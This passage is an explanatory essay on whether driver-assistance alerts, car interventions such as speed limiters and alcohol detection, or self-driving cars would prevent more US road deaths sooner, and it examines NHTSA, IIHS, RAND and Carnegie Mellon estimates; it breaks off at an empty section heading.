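# Driver-assistance alerts and self-driving cars: which would prevent more road deaths sooner

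## How people die in and around cars, and how a car can respond

Many cars on sale today have cameras, radar and software that help the driver, and a small number of cars drive themselves with nobody at the wheel. Some safety researchers and campaigners want governments and carmakers to put alerts first. An alert is a light, sound, vibration or message that informs the driver and leaves the driving to them. It can warn a driver who is speeding, drunk, drowsy or distracted, who is nearing a place with many past crashes, or who may have left a child on the back seat. Others would put the effort into self-driving cars, cars that brake or limit their speed automatically, or safer roads and stricter enforcement. Much of the disagreement is about how soon each measure would take effect, because one that works moderately well and reaches most cars in ten years may save more people than an excellent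 one that takes forty. The size of each problem also matters, and it varies enormously.

### The yearly toll

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal vehicle-safety regulator, counts everyone who dies within 30 days of a crash on a public road. It counted 39,254 deaths in 2024. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) projects 36,640 deaths for 2025, a fall of 6.7%. *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, an NHTSA release from November 2026, estimates 16,750 deaths from January to June 2026, 2.5% fewer than in the same months of 2025.

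These totals change a good deal for reasons mostly unrelated to equipment in cars. US deaths rose from 32,744 in 2014 to 43,230 in 2021, most steeply during the pandemic, and then fell for 15 quarters in a row. A change of 10,000 deaths would hide the effect of almost any single technology, so the national total is a poor test of whether a given alert works.

The European Union has roughly 100 million more people than the United States but about half as many road deaths. Its final count for 2025 is 19,350, according to the European Commission's *Road safety statistics for 2025 confirm drop in EU road deaths* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU road deaths fell 3% in 2025 but stark gaps remain* (2026) reported that this is 3% below 2024 and 15% below 2019, and that rates range from 19 deaths per million people in Sweden to 71 in Bulgaria.

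Worldwide, 1.16 million people died on the roads in 2025, according to the World Health Organization's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026). The 21% refers to the death rate since 2011. The number of deaths fell by only 9%, according to Global NCAP's *WHO reports road safety progress as global leaders adopt new Declaration*. More than half of the dead were not in a car, and nearly a third were motorcyclists. Equipment in a car can save a pedestrian whom that car would have hit, but it does nothing for a motorcyclist who runs off the road alone, and it does little in places where few people buy new cars.

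### Speed and alcohol

NHTSA breaks the US toll down by what the drivers were doing. In 2024, 11,288 people died in speeding-related crashes, 29% of the total, according to NHTSA's *Speeding* (2026). In the same year 11,904 people, or 30%, died in crashes with at least one alcohol-impaired driver, according to NHTSA's *Alcohol-Impaired Driving* (2026). Both figures were down from 2023, when they stood at 11,913 and 12,382. (Earlier publications give 11,775 and 12,429 for 2023; NHTSA has since revised them.)

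Neither percentage is the share of deaths caused by speed or alcohol. NHTSA calls a crash alcohol-impaired if any driver in it had a blood alcohol concentration of at least 0.08 grams per decilitre, the legal limit in every state but Utah, where it is lower. If a sober driver runs a red light and kills someone in a car whose driver is over the limit, the death still counts as alcohol-impaired. Such cases seem to be rare. In *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress, NHTSA estimates that alcohol is a causal factor in 94% of crashes that involve an impaired driver. These crashes can have other causal factors too, and the report lists speeding, reckless behaviour and mechanical failure among them.

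NHTSA labels a crash speeding-related if any driver faced a speeding-related charge, or if a police officer recorded racing, driving above the posted limit, or driving too fast for conditions as a factor. A driver doing 50 mph on ice in a 55 mph zone may count as speeding, but a device that compares the car's speed with the posted limit would not warn the driver. Most speeding drivers in fatal crashes (8,642 of 10,446) were on dry roads, but officers can record "too fast for conditions" there too. A speed warning could therefore address fewer than the 11,288 speeding-related deaths, though how many fewer is unknown.

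The two groups also overlap. In 2024, 37% of speeding drivers in fatal crashes were alcohol-impaired, compared with 17% of drivers who were not speeding. The 3,880 drivers who were both speeding and impaired made up about a third of all the impaired drivers. Adding the 29% of deaths that involved speeding to the 30% that involved alcohol would therefore count thousands of deaths twice.

Speeding and alcohol-impaired drivers look less likely than the average driver to heed a dashboard chime, though the NHTSA data don't prove it. Half of the speeding drivers of passenger vehicles in fatal crashes wore no seat belt, compared with 21% of those who were not speeding. Twenty-seven percent of speeding drivers had no valid licence. Among the alcohol deaths, 68% came in crashes where a driver had a blood alcohol concentration of 0.15 or more, nearly twice the usual limit. Impaired drivers made up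 61% of the alcohol deaths and their passengers another 12%. The remaining 3,174 people were in other vehicles, on foot or on bicycles.

### Children in hot cars

Children who die of heatstroke in parked cars do not appear in the road toll, because there is no crash. *Heatstroke Deaths of Children in Vehicles* (2026), a running US tally, records 1,071 deaths since 1998, an average of 37 a year. There were 35 in 2025 and 26 in 2026 up to 10 November. NHTSA puts alcohol-impaired driving deaths at one every 44 minutes, or 37 in a little over 27 hours. A measure that cut speeding deaths by a third of one percent would save as many lives as a perfect hot-car device in every US vehicle.

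That comparison shows there is a limit to how many deaths the device could prevent, but a cheap and reliable one could still be worth fitting to protect small children, who have no say in the matter. A system that only reminds parents could prevent even fewer deaths. Media reports on the 1,041 deaths from 1998 to 2025 show that caregivers forgot 53% of the children, or about 20 a year. Another 24% got into the car on their own, and caregivers knowingly left 22%.

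### Alerts, automatic intervention and self-driving

Suppose the car in front has stopped and the driver behind has not noticed. With an alert, the car beeps, and the driver must hear the beep, understand it and brake in time. With automatic intervention, the car brakes by itself, but a human is still the driver. Other interventions steer the car back into its lane, limit its speed or prevent the engine from starting. With self-driving, the car does all the driving, so no human has to notice the stopped car.

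Many systems combine a warning with an intervention. Alexandra Mueller, a scientist at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, explains in *Advanced driver assistance* that the usual front-crash system warns first and brakes if the driver does not respond. She also says the main weakness of a warning alone is that many drivers who drift out of their lane and crash are asleep or otherwise incapacitated and cannot act on it. Both warnings and interventions can be false alarms, triggered when nothing is wrong. A needless beep annoys people, but a needless refusal to start can leave a sober person stranded, so a system that intervenes has to be right far more often than one that only warns.

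Engineers and regulators describe automation with six levels, which the standards body SAE International defined.

| Level | What the car does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns or brakes briefly at most | All the driving |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | The rest of the driving |
| 2 (partial automation) | Steers and controls speed together | Watches the road throughout |
| 3 | All the driving, in certain conditions | Stands by to take over on request |
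| 4 (self-driving) | All the driving, within set conditions or places | Nothing, within those conditions |
| 5 | All the driving, anywhere | Nothing |

The levels measure how much of the driving a car takes over for long stretches, not how safe the car is. Automatic emergency braking, one of the most useful systems on the market, leaves a car at level 0 because it acts only for a moment. Mueller reports that IIHS found no fewer crashes in vehicles with partial automation than in vehicles from the same makers with only crash-avoidance features.

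The most important distinction in the debate is between levels 2 and 4, and product names obscure it. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is partial automation, or level 2, because the driver must watch the road throughout and be ready to take over. Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist are also level 2. Level 4 cars, such as Waymo's driverless taxis, carry passengers and freight in certain places, but individuals cannot yet buy one. There are no level 5 cars.

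The alerts at issue are of four kinds:

- A speed warning comes from intelligent speed assistance (ISA), which finds the local limit from satellite positioning, digital maps and cameras that read signs. In GHSA's *Intelligent Speed Assistance*, a 2026 guide from the US association of state highway safety offices, the authors separate this advisory form from active ISA, which limits engine power.
- A hazard-area notice tells the driver that the car is approaching a place with many past crashes or a known present danger.
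- A rear-seat reminder appears at the end of a trip if someone opened a rear door before it; it senses no one, unlike occupant detection, which uses sensors to find a living person in a parked car.
- A warning to a drunk, drowsy or distracted driver depends on driver monitoring, in which software infers the driver's state from cameras or from the way the car is moving.

### Estimating the deaths that a measure prevents

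A short formula puts all of these measures on the same scale:

Deaths prevented = target deaths × fitted share × share of time switched on × effectiveness

Target deaths are the yearly deaths of the kind that the measure could in principle prevent. The fitted share is the proportion of all driving done in vehicles that have the system. This is not quite the same as the proportion of vehicles that have it, since some cars are driven many more miles than others. Effectiveness is the share of target deaths that the measure prevents in vehicles that have it and use it.

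Take a warning aimed at 1,000 deaths a year. If cars with the system do 20% of all driving, it can reach 200 of those deaths. If drivers keep it on half the time, 100 are left. If it prevents 20% of those, it saves 20 people a year:

1,000 × 20% × 50% × 20% = 20

So a warning that prevents one in five deaths where it operates prevents only 2% of deaths overall. Because the terms multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the result, and only a very high value in one term can make up for a very low value in another.

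Real values vary widely. IIHS researchers looked at more than 2,000 vehicles arriving at dealerships in 2023 and found automatic emergency braking switched on in 93% of them. Among vehicles with a lane departure warning but no steering correction, the warning was on in only 57%. On effectiveness, an earlier IIHS study found that a forward collision warning alone reduced rear-end crashes by 27%, while warning and automatic braking together cut them in half. (Those are crashes of all kinds, most of which kill nobody, so the figures do not carry straight over to deaths.)

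The share of cars fitted with a safety feature is the slowest factor to change. Electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids, first appeared on US cars in the 1995 model year and became standard on all new models in 2017. Mueller expects it will take until the 2030s for 95% of vehicles on the road to have it.

Self-driving cars address nearly every kind of crash that a car can cause, nobody in a driverless taxi can switch the system off, and IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile for Waymo's cars than for human drivers in the same cities. The obstacle is the formula's fitted share, because Americans drove about 3.3 trillion miles in 2025, so each percentage point means 33 billion self-driven miles a year. Where the cars can go also matters, since most fatal crashes happen off the interstates. IIHS calculated in 2016 that flawless automation of every interstate mile would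 reduce deaths by at most 17%.

The formula can mislead in two ways. First, it treats drivers who leave a system on and drivers who turn it off as equally dangerous. If people heading for a fatal crash keep the warning on only a quarter of the time, while drivers in general keep it on half the time, the system in the example above would save 10 lives instead of 20. Given what NHTSA found about seat belts and speeding drivers, the formula seems likely to overestimate the lives saved by speed warnings.

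The other mistake is adding up the results for measures that target some of the same deaths. Suppose 1,000 deaths involve both speed and alcohol, and a speed limiter would prevent 20% of them and an alcohol detector 30%. Adding these gives 500 deaths prevented. But if the two act independently, the limiter prevents 200 and the detector prevents 30% of the remaining 800, or 240, for a total of 440.

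## The case for alerts first

The main argument for alerts is that they could save lives sooner. A self-driving car has to handle everything that can happen on its roads before it can safely carry anyone without a driver, while a warning system only has to detect one thing, such as a car drifting over a lane line or doing 50 in a 35 mph zone, and the driver handles the rest. Many new cars already have the cameras, radar and satellite positioning that a warning needs, so it adds little to the price. On this view, each year that carmakers and regulators wait for self-driving cars, people die whom existing equipment could have saved.

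In Carnegie Mellon University's *Study Finds Big Benefits in Embracing Vehicle Safety Tech* (2019), the engineer Corey Harper said that "we don't have to wait for a future with fully self-driving cars" to get many of the benefits of sensing and automation. His colleague Costa Samaras called the warnings they had studied "cheap and getting cheaper".

A 2017 essay in The Conversation describes a precedent. In March 1953, a highway-safety committee of the US National Research Council contacted Vladimir Zworykin, a television pioneer at RCA who was working on a car that would follow a cable in the road. RCA's engineers predicted automated highways by 1975. Meanwhile, federal officials largely ignored military and university researchers who were measuring how much force the human body can absorb. That research led to seat belts, padded dashboards and airbags. NHTSA estimates that vehicle safety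 technologies saved over 600,000 lives between 1960 and 2012.

The story is good evidence for cheap, incremental equipment but weaker evidence for alerts, because an airbag inflates whether or not the driver is paying attention.

The essay's forecast that fully automated cars were "still many years away" has held up for private motorists, but not for taxi passengers in some cities. Mueller writes that full automation "won't be parked in your driveway anytime soon".

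The argument also relies on most deaths having a few known causes. Dan Reider, an engineer, wrote in Traffic Technology Today in 2024 that the vast majority of US road deaths involve drivers who are speeding, impaired or both. That is too strong. In NHTSA's 2024 counts, about half of deaths involved speeding, alcohol or both, and including drugs would raise the share by an unknown amount. Half is still a very large share of deaths to try to prevent, but the best-known estimates of what alerts could achieve don't cover speed or alcohol. They cover forward collision warning, lane departure warning and blind-spot warning, which tells a driver that another vehicle is alongside and out of view.

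### The claim that driver assistance could cut deaths by a third

The 2017 essay also contains the most ambitious of these estimates, that road deaths could fall "by up to one-third" if every US car had certain elements of self-driving systems, namely adaptive cruise control, lane departure warnings and head-on collision avoidance. This estimate isn't for alerts alone, because adaptive cruise control changes the car's speed by itself.

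The essay credits the figure to research by one of its authors without naming the study. It probably comes from work at Carnegie Mellon that Hendrickson and Harper summarise in *Safety and Cost Assessment of Connected and Automated Vehicles*. The researchers took government records of US crashes in 2012 and kept those with one or two vehicles, about 94% of the total. They then picked out the crashes relevant to each warning: rear-end collisions for forward collision warning, drifting out of lane for lane departure warning, and lane-change collisions for blind-spot warning. They also allowed for the minimum speed at which each system works, and assumed that every car had all three warnings and that the warnings worked every time. On those assumptions, the warnings could prevent or make less severe 1.3 million crashes a year. These include 10,000 fatal crashes, roughly a third of the 31,000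 or so in 2012.

In the formula for deaths prevented, 10,000 is close to the number of target deaths, with the alerts assumed to be fitted to every car, always switched on and 100% effective. A driver who falls asleep and drifts into a tree therefore counts as saved because the lane warning would have sounded, as does a drunk driver who would have ignored it.

Other researchers have reached similar figures. ABC News' *New Technology Successful in Reducing Severity of Car Crashes* gives an older estimate that crash-avoidance technology could prevent, or change the outcome of, up to 31% of fatal crashes. The AAA Foundation's *Potential Reduction in Crashes, Injuries and Deaths from Large-Scale Deployment* gives 29% of deaths in crashes that involve passenger vehicles, for a package that includes automatic braking and lane keeping. The agreement doesn't show that the equipment would save that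 many lives, because these are all estimates of how many crashes it might be relevant to. The AAA Foundation states that it did not try to quantify the likely real-world reduction.

The Carnegie Mellon ceiling has also fallen each time the group has recalculated it. The oldest estimate was "up to one-third" of fatal crashes. With 2015 data it was 7,200 crashes, about a fifth of the total, and with 2019 data it was 4,711. Much of the first drop came from lane departure warning, whose share fell from about 9,000 fatal crashes to 4,100. The study using 2015 data left out crashes in rain, fog and sleet, when cameras may not see the lane markings, while the earlier one left out only those in snow. The researchers did not think this fully explained the drop.

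### The 2019 cost-benefit study

The 7,200 figure comes from Khan, Harper and colleagues (2019), in *Net-societal and Net-private Benefits of Some Existing Vehicle Crash Avoidance Technologies*. Besides the ceiling, they calculated what the warnings would achieve at the effectiveness seen in insurance records. The Highway Loss Data Institute, an insurance research body, had compared collision claims for cars that had each feature with claims for similar cars that did not. Claims were 3.08% less frequent with blind-spot warning, 0.34% with forward collision warning and 0.12% with lane departure warning. The researchers added these up to get 3.54% and assumed that crashes would fall by the same percentage if every car had all three:

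- 6.3 million crashes × 3.54% = about 223,000 crashes prevented
- 223,000 × $168,600, the average cost of a crash to society = $37.6 billion
- Each remaining crash would cost about $160 more, partly because some cars had expensive headlights that break in a collision. This takes off about $1 billion, leaving $36.6 billion.
- Fitting 243 million vehicles at $575 each, spread over the life of the car, would cost $16 billion a year, leaving a net benefit of $20.6 billion.

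The university's press release combined results from the two calculations. It said the warnings could bring a net benefit of more than $20 billion a year and prevent 1.6 million crashes, including 7,200 fatal ones. But the $20 billion figure is based on preventing 223,000 crashes, about a seventh as many. The study estimates that preventing all 1.6 million would bring a benefit of $264 billion.

*Driver Warning Technologies and Partial Vehicle Automation Save Lives and Money*, a policy brief by Caldwell, Harper and colleagues (2021), contains a related mistake. It gives an annual benefit of roughly $40 billion and adds that the benefit would exceed $250 billion if all vehicles had the technology, but both figures already assume that all vehicles have it. The larger figure also assumes that the warnings stop every relevant crash, which a law requiring them in every car would not achieve.

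A 3.54% fall in crashes would prevent about 1,300 deaths a year at 2025's toll if deaths fell in the same proportion, but even that is doubtful. Nearly nine-tenths of the 3.54% comes from blind-spot warning, which is relevant to only 150 fatal crashes a year. Lane departure warning is relevant to 4,100 but hardly changed the number of claims. The study also values each prevented crash at the average cost of all crashes, 71% of which is lost life and quality of life. If the warnings mostly prevent scrapes between cars changing lanes, its estimate of the benefit is too high. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that later work should take crash severity into account.

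The insurance figures could also be too low, since a claim can follow any sort of collision, including many that no warning addresses. Studies of police-reported crashes find larger benefits from the warnings. Khan and colleagues cite an IIHS finding that lane departure warning cut injury crashes of the relevant types by 21%. They regard their own estimate of net benefit as a lower bound because they expect the technology to improve and get cheaper. That seems reasonable for a monetary estimate, but it is a guess about future products.

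The same group updated the work in Harper, Hendrickson and Yang (2024), in *Estimating the Effects of Vehicle Automation and Vehicle Weight and Size*, using claims data published from 2017 to 2019. The warnings now reduced claims by 4.03%. With automatic emergency braking added, the reduction was 8.82%. Braking would add $2.3 billion to the yearly cost of equipping every vehicle and $53 billion to the yearly benefit, so it looks like a far better buy than the warnings on their own. (The braking figure is shakier, since it rests on three premium makes and about 400,000 insured vehicle-years, against 6.8 million for blind-spot warning.)

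| Estimate | Crash data | Assumed effectiveness | Yearly result if every car had the warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrickson and Harper, ceiling | 2012 | 100% of relevant crashes | 10,000 fatal crashes prevented or made less severe |
| Khan and colleagues, ceiling | 2015 | 100% of relevant crashes | 7,200 fatal crashes prevented or made less severe |
| Harper and colleagues, ceiling | 2019 | 100% of relevant crashes | 4,711 fatal crashes prevented or made less severe |
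| Khan and colleagues, from insurance claims | 2015 | 3.54% of all crashes | $36.6 billion benefit before costs |
| Harper and colleagues, from insurance claims | 2019 | 4.03% of all crashes | $42.8 billion benefit before costs |

Harper and colleagues also estimated how many lives the equipment had already saved. They counted the vehicles in 2019 crashes that had at least one of the features as standard, then used the claims data to estimate that about 37,000 more would have crashed without it. Multiplying this by the average of 0.003 deaths per crashed vehicle gave 111 lives saved, about 90% of them in vehicles with automatic braking. The 2021 brief had estimated that warnings alone saved 43 lives in 2018.

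These numbers are small mainly because fewer than 5% of the vehicles that crashed in 2019 had any of the features as standard. The brief gives the airbag as an example of slow spread, since it arrived in 1984 and was still missing from 13% of vehicles in 2010. *AASHTO Safety Summit* (Kilcarr, 2026), a report on a meeting of state highway officials, describes new safety technologies as still "gradually filtering" into the market. Alerts have a head start on self-driving cars, but they also spread only as people replace their cars.

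### Speed: a warning as the minimum

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents and can recommend rules but not impose them, made the most prominent official call for an alert. In November 2023 it asked NHTSA to require all new cars to have intelligent speed assistance that would "at a minimum" warn a speeding driver, and it asked 17 carmakers to install the technology without waiting for a rule (NTSB, 2023).

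The crash behind the recommendation happened in January 2022, when a Dodge Challenger ran a red light near North Las Vegas at 103 mph and hit other vehicles. Nine people died, including the Challenger's driver, who was impaired by cocaine and PCP and had a string of speeding offences. A warning chime probably would not have made much difference. The board seems to have recognised this, because it also asked NHTSA to help states set up programmes that put speed-limiting devices in repeat offenders' cars. Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, told NPR, in a story carried by Michigan Public (2023), that "nobody has a right to speed" and that the board wanted technology "to prevent speeding".

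The board has since moved further towards intervention, at least for cars with partial automation. The NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, a page updated in April 2026, lists recommendations for federal guidelines under which automatic emergency braking, active speed assistance and driver monitoring would work while the car is steering itself.

The Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA) more openly favours speed limiters. Its May 2026 guide recommends active intelligent speed assistance (ISA), above all for repeat speeders, fleet drivers and teenagers. The SteerSafe Partnership, a coalition formed by two companies that sell active ISA, partly funded the guide, which is a reason to treat its recommendations with some caution.

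The guide's headline projection is that active ISA could prevent approximately 14,000 to 22,000 US fatal crashes a year. It assumes limiters that drivers cannot refuse, so it doesn't support the case for warnings. It also seems too high. GHSA calculated it by applying percentages from a 2005 study to all US fatal crashes in 2023. The study projected that a mandatory limiter in every vehicle would cut fatal crashes by 37%, or by 59% if it also adjusted to weather and road conditions. But the guide attributes only 10,541 of the 2023 crashes to speeding, so preventing every one of them would not reach the bottom of the range. The rest would have to come from crashes that police did not link to speed. Some of those probably did involve speeding, but several thousand is a lot to assume.

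The best argument for systems that only warn drivers may be that people will accept them. GHSA cites an IIHS survey in which more than 60% of drivers found a speed warning acceptable, while about half said the same of a speed limiter.

### Drunk drivers and children in hot cars

Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), the main US group campaigning against drunk driving, wants every new car to have technology that stops a drunk person from driving it, not just an alert. A 2021 law directs NHTSA to write a rule to that effect. MADD's *HALT Drunk Driving Law*, a 2026 factsheet, argues much as the Carnegie Mellon researchers do that the equipment exists, is cheap, and is partly in the car already. MADD says that software to detect impairment could cost less than $10 per vehicle where a car already has driver monitoring, and that a breath sensor would cost $150 to $200 at first. The low cost of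 sensors therefore supports intervention as much as it supports alerts.

MADD says that putting the technology in every new car "will save more than 10,000 lives each year", and credits the estimate to IIHS. Saving 10,000 lives in 2024 would have meant preventing about 84% of alcohol-impaired driving deaths. The system could do that only if it seldom failed and nearly every car on the road had it, which would take many years after every new car came with it.

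MADD's evidence that intervention works comes from ignition interlocks, the breathalysers that courts order for convicted drunk drivers. Walford (2026), in *In-Car Breathalyzers Have Stopped 5.7 Million Drunk Driving Attempts*, reports MADD's count of 5.7 million blocked attempts to start a car since 2006, with more than 336,000 in 2025. Most of those trips would not have ended in a crash, and the drivers had little choice about having the device.

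A plain alert makes most sense for preventing hot-car deaths. A parent who has forgotten a sleeping baby is sober, standing next to the car and will act at once on a reminder, whereas a drunk or reckless driver may not. Even so, Kids and Car Safety, a US charity that campaigns on these deaths, has pressed for sensors that detect the child. These could also protect children who climb into a parked car by themselves.

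## The case for putting self-driving or other measures first

A warning saves a life only if the driver acts on it, and many drivers in fatal crashes are drunk, asleep or speeding on purpose. Critics of the alerts-first view share this objection but propose different remedies. Some would replace human drivers with self-driving cars, and others would let the car overrule the driver. A third group would put money and political effort into safer streets, speed cameras and court-ordered devices for offenders.

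### Self-driving cars first

Developers of self-driving cars base their case on the causes of crashes. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told the US Senate Commerce Committee in *Written Testimony* (2026) that errors such as impairment, distraction and speeding contribute to the vast majority of preventable road deaths. Jeff Farrah runs the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, whose members include Waymo, Uber and Ford. In *Testimony of Jeff Farrah* (2026), given at the same hearing, he said that self-driving cars "do not drive distracted, angry, impaired, or tired". He also called driver assistance "important and helpful", but his argument implies that it is limited by its reliance on the driver. A drowsiness alert has to rouse the driver, who must then pull over, whereas a driverless taxi can keep going while its passenger sleeps.

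Self-driving cars remove human errors but make their own. Henry Liu, who leads a transport research centre at the University of Michigan, told the transport writer David Zipper that about 95% of the situations in which self-driving cars crash or disengage are routine for humans (*We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, 2026). Because the net result matters, advocates rely heavily on crash records, above all Waymo's count of 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 270 million miles.

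Some doctors find those records convincing. Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon in Pennsylvania, wrote in The New York Times in December 2025 that he saw driverless cars as "a public health breakthrough". In an interview carried by New Hampshire Public Radio (2025), he said that if road deaths were a disease, "we would have declared war". In May 2026 Slotkin, the cardiologist Eric Topol and 18 other clinicians made their case in Doximity's *An Open Letter from the Medical Community on America's Road Deaths*. They compare driverless cars to a treatment whose benefit is large enough for doctors to push for a new standard of care. Their main evidence is a study of 56.7 million driverless miles, in which crashes causing serious injury or death were 85% less frequent than among human drivers on the same streets. They want states such as New York and Massachusetts to drop "unwarranted regulatory barriers".

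Waymo employees wrote that study, as Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026) points out. Slotkin told Axios that neither he nor Topol is paid for the advocacy or has a financial interest in a self-driving company. The clinicians seem aware of the problem with relying on company research, since they ask for crash rates per mile from every operator and for independent audits that check company figures against police reports, insurance claims and medical records. Doctors would want the same before changing a treatment based on its maker's own study, so the medical comparison supports the clinicians' call for data at least as well as their call to move quickly.

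The clinicians don't rank self-driving above other measures, and write that it is "not a replacement" for safer infrastructure, speed enforcement or work against impaired driving. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, favors self-driving. In his opening statement at the February hearing, which the committee published as *Chairman Cruz*, he contrasted self-driving cars, which never drive drunk or text, with "expensive junk mandates" imposed on carmakers.

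Advocates rarely discuss the possibility that self-driving cars could fail because the worst drivers keep driving, much as alerts may fail because those drivers ignore them. Farrah cites a study by Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, which estimated that replacing 1.3% of California's drivers with self-driving cars could have prevented 411 deaths from 2020 to 2022, and that replacing 13% could have prevented 1,342. Replacing ten times as many drivers would have saved little more than three times as many lives, which suggests that the study took the most dangerous drivers off the road first. In practice, nobody gets to choose who switches. A drunk person may well take a driverless taxi home, but people who enjoy driving fast will probably be among the last to give up driving.

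### RAND's argument against waiting

*The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a US research organisation, compares three possible rules for when people can buy self-driving cars. The first allows sales once the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver, and the others wait until they are 75% or 90% safer.

Kalra and Groves built a model that estimates road deaths year by year, with and without self-driving cars. The model does not forecast anything by itself, because the user supplies the assumptions. In their documentation, Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, list them:

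- how much people would drive if there were no self-driving cars, and how much more or less they drive once there are
- how the safety of ordinary cars changes
- when self-driving cars arrive and how far they spread
- how safe they are at first and later, and whether owners can upgrade the ones already on the road

The share of road deaths that self-driving cars prevent is roughly the share of driving they do multiplied by how much safer they are than human drivers. If they do 10% of all driving and are 10% safer, deaths fall by about 1%. If they do 80% of the driving and are 90% safer, deaths fall by about 72%. An early launch therefore saves few lives directly in its first few years. Most of the benefit comes decades later, and launching early makes it arrive sooner.

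RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) illustrates this with two scenarios:

| | Early launch | Late launch |
|---|---|---|
| Cars on sale from | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10% better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Nearly perfect (about 90% better) from | 2035 | 2040 |
| 80% of US miles by | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

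In the late-launch scenario, buyers trust the cars from the start, so the cars account for 80% of miles driven after 30 years instead of 40. Even so, a late launch saves only about half as many people as an early one.

Kalra and Groves modeled 500 futures with different assumptions. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017), the 10% rule saved more lives than the stricter rules in nearly all conditions in the short term and in all of them in the long term. In some futures, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths, and in others the death totals were about the same.

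Kalra and Groves assumed that self-driving software learns largely from experience on the road, so banning early models would also slow the progress that would make later ones safe. Waiting would lead to few additional deaths only if the cars could improve quickly without widespread use, which Kalra and Groves thought implausible.

Events since 2017 have cast doubt on that judgement. Nobody could buy a self-driving car in 2020, and private buyers still can't. Yet Waymo reports its 82% reduction in injury crashes from a fleet that does less than a hundredth of one percent of US driving, or just over 4 million miles a week according to an update covering its first 170 million miles. Rapid improvement without mass deployment seems to have happened, at least for injury crashes in the cities Waymo serves. That weakens the case for selling barely adequate cars in order to train them, but not the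 case against delay in general, since a car already much safer than human drivers would pass a strict rule as well as a lenient one.

The 10% rule would also be hard to apply. In an earlier RAND report, *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability on deaths and injuries. The smaller the margin over human drivers, the more miles it takes to prove, so the 10% advantage this lenient rule requires would be the hardest for a regulator to confirm. Kalra said in 2017 that what was missing was a way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety.

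Kalra and Groves suggested a middle ground rather than the most lenient rule, which would allow cars just better than the average driver. They wrote that this standard "may be too permissive given social expectations". Kalra worried that one bad crash could set off a backlash that halted the industry, which might lead to the most deaths of all. When the report came out, Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a self-driving start-up. RAND states that neither he nor the companies he worked for influenced the report.

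The main limitation of RAND's analysis for choosing between alerts and self-driving is that it compared introducing self-driving cars early with introducing them later, but not with anything else a government might do in the meantime. The results also depend on how safe ordinary cars are assumed to be. If alerts and automatic braking made human drivers 20% safer, a self-driving car that was 10% safer than today's average driver would be more dangerous than the person it replaced.

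### Cars that overrule the driver

The record of the driver in the North Las Vegas crash that killed nine people shows why some safety officials have lost patience with trying to persuade drivers. His licence was suspended from December 2017 to January 2020, and he then had speeding entries on five dates between August 2020 and December 2021, the last seven weeks before the crash (NTSB, 2024). Fines and a suspension had not changed how he drove, and NTSB investigators concluded that cars need technology to prevent speeding.

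Advocates of this approach argue that the car, not the driver, should make the decision. Automatic emergency braking already works this way, and Cantwell (2026), in *Sen. Cantwell Opening Statement*, credits it with cutting injuries from rear collisions by 60%. These advocates also want cars to keep to the speed limit and not move if the driver is drunk.

A speed limiter restrains drunk drivers without having to detect alcohol. A drunk driver held to 35 mph may still hit someone, but the victim is more likely to survive at that speed. About a third of the impaired drivers in fatal crashes in 2024 were also speeding. In Streetsblog USA's *Fed Panel Wants to Confront the Role of Aggressive Auto Advertising* (2023), Homendy, the NTSB's chair, urged the Department of Transportation to make speed-limiting technology part of its strategy against impaired driving.

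IIHS plans to use its car ratings to the same end, adding several features that address risky driving to its award criteria by 2030 or sooner. Some of these features can detect such driving and possibly intervene. David Harkey, its president, told a House committee that a federal mandate for alcohol detection could save nearly 11,000 lives a year. According to FenderBender's *Insurance Institute for Highway Safety Adds Vehicle Technology*, the IIHS estimate that MADD quotes applies only if every vehicle on the road, not just every new one, has the equipment.

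The objection is that some of the technology doesn't work yet, as the Reason Foundation, a US free-market think tank, argues in *Examining ignition kill switch mandates for technology that isn’t ready*. The 2021 law requires equipment that detects impairment accurately and without the driver having to do anything special, such as blowing into a tube. NHTSA told Congress in February 2026 that current systems lack the precision, speed and reliability that the law demands. The devices it reviewed were prototypes that could not reliably infer blood alcohol from breath or touch, so the agency could not write the repeatable test that an enforceable standard needs.

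Harkey accepts that alcohol detection is still in development but argues that a mandate would probably give it the push it needs. Evidence so far favours those who doubt this, since the law set a 2024 deadline for the final rule and NHTSA missed it, though a finished rule might have put more pressure on carmakers. The Reason Foundation goes too far when it says the technology "doesn't exist yet", having just described three types of it. Its objection also applies mainly to alcohol detection, because carmakers already sell automatic braking and commercial fleets already use speed limiters.

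Public acceptance is the other obstacle, and it explains why many supporters of intervention also support alerts. IIHS's *In-vehicle alerts, speed limiters needed to curb epidemic of aggressive driving* describes the advice of the Road to Zero Coalition, a group led by the National Safety Council. The coalition recommends speed warnings "as a starting point" for ordinary drivers, and either speed assistance or limiters for commercial and public fleets. An employer can require limiters on its own vans, but a government that tries to require them on every family car may end up with neither limiters nor warnings.

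### Streets, enforcement and proven programmes

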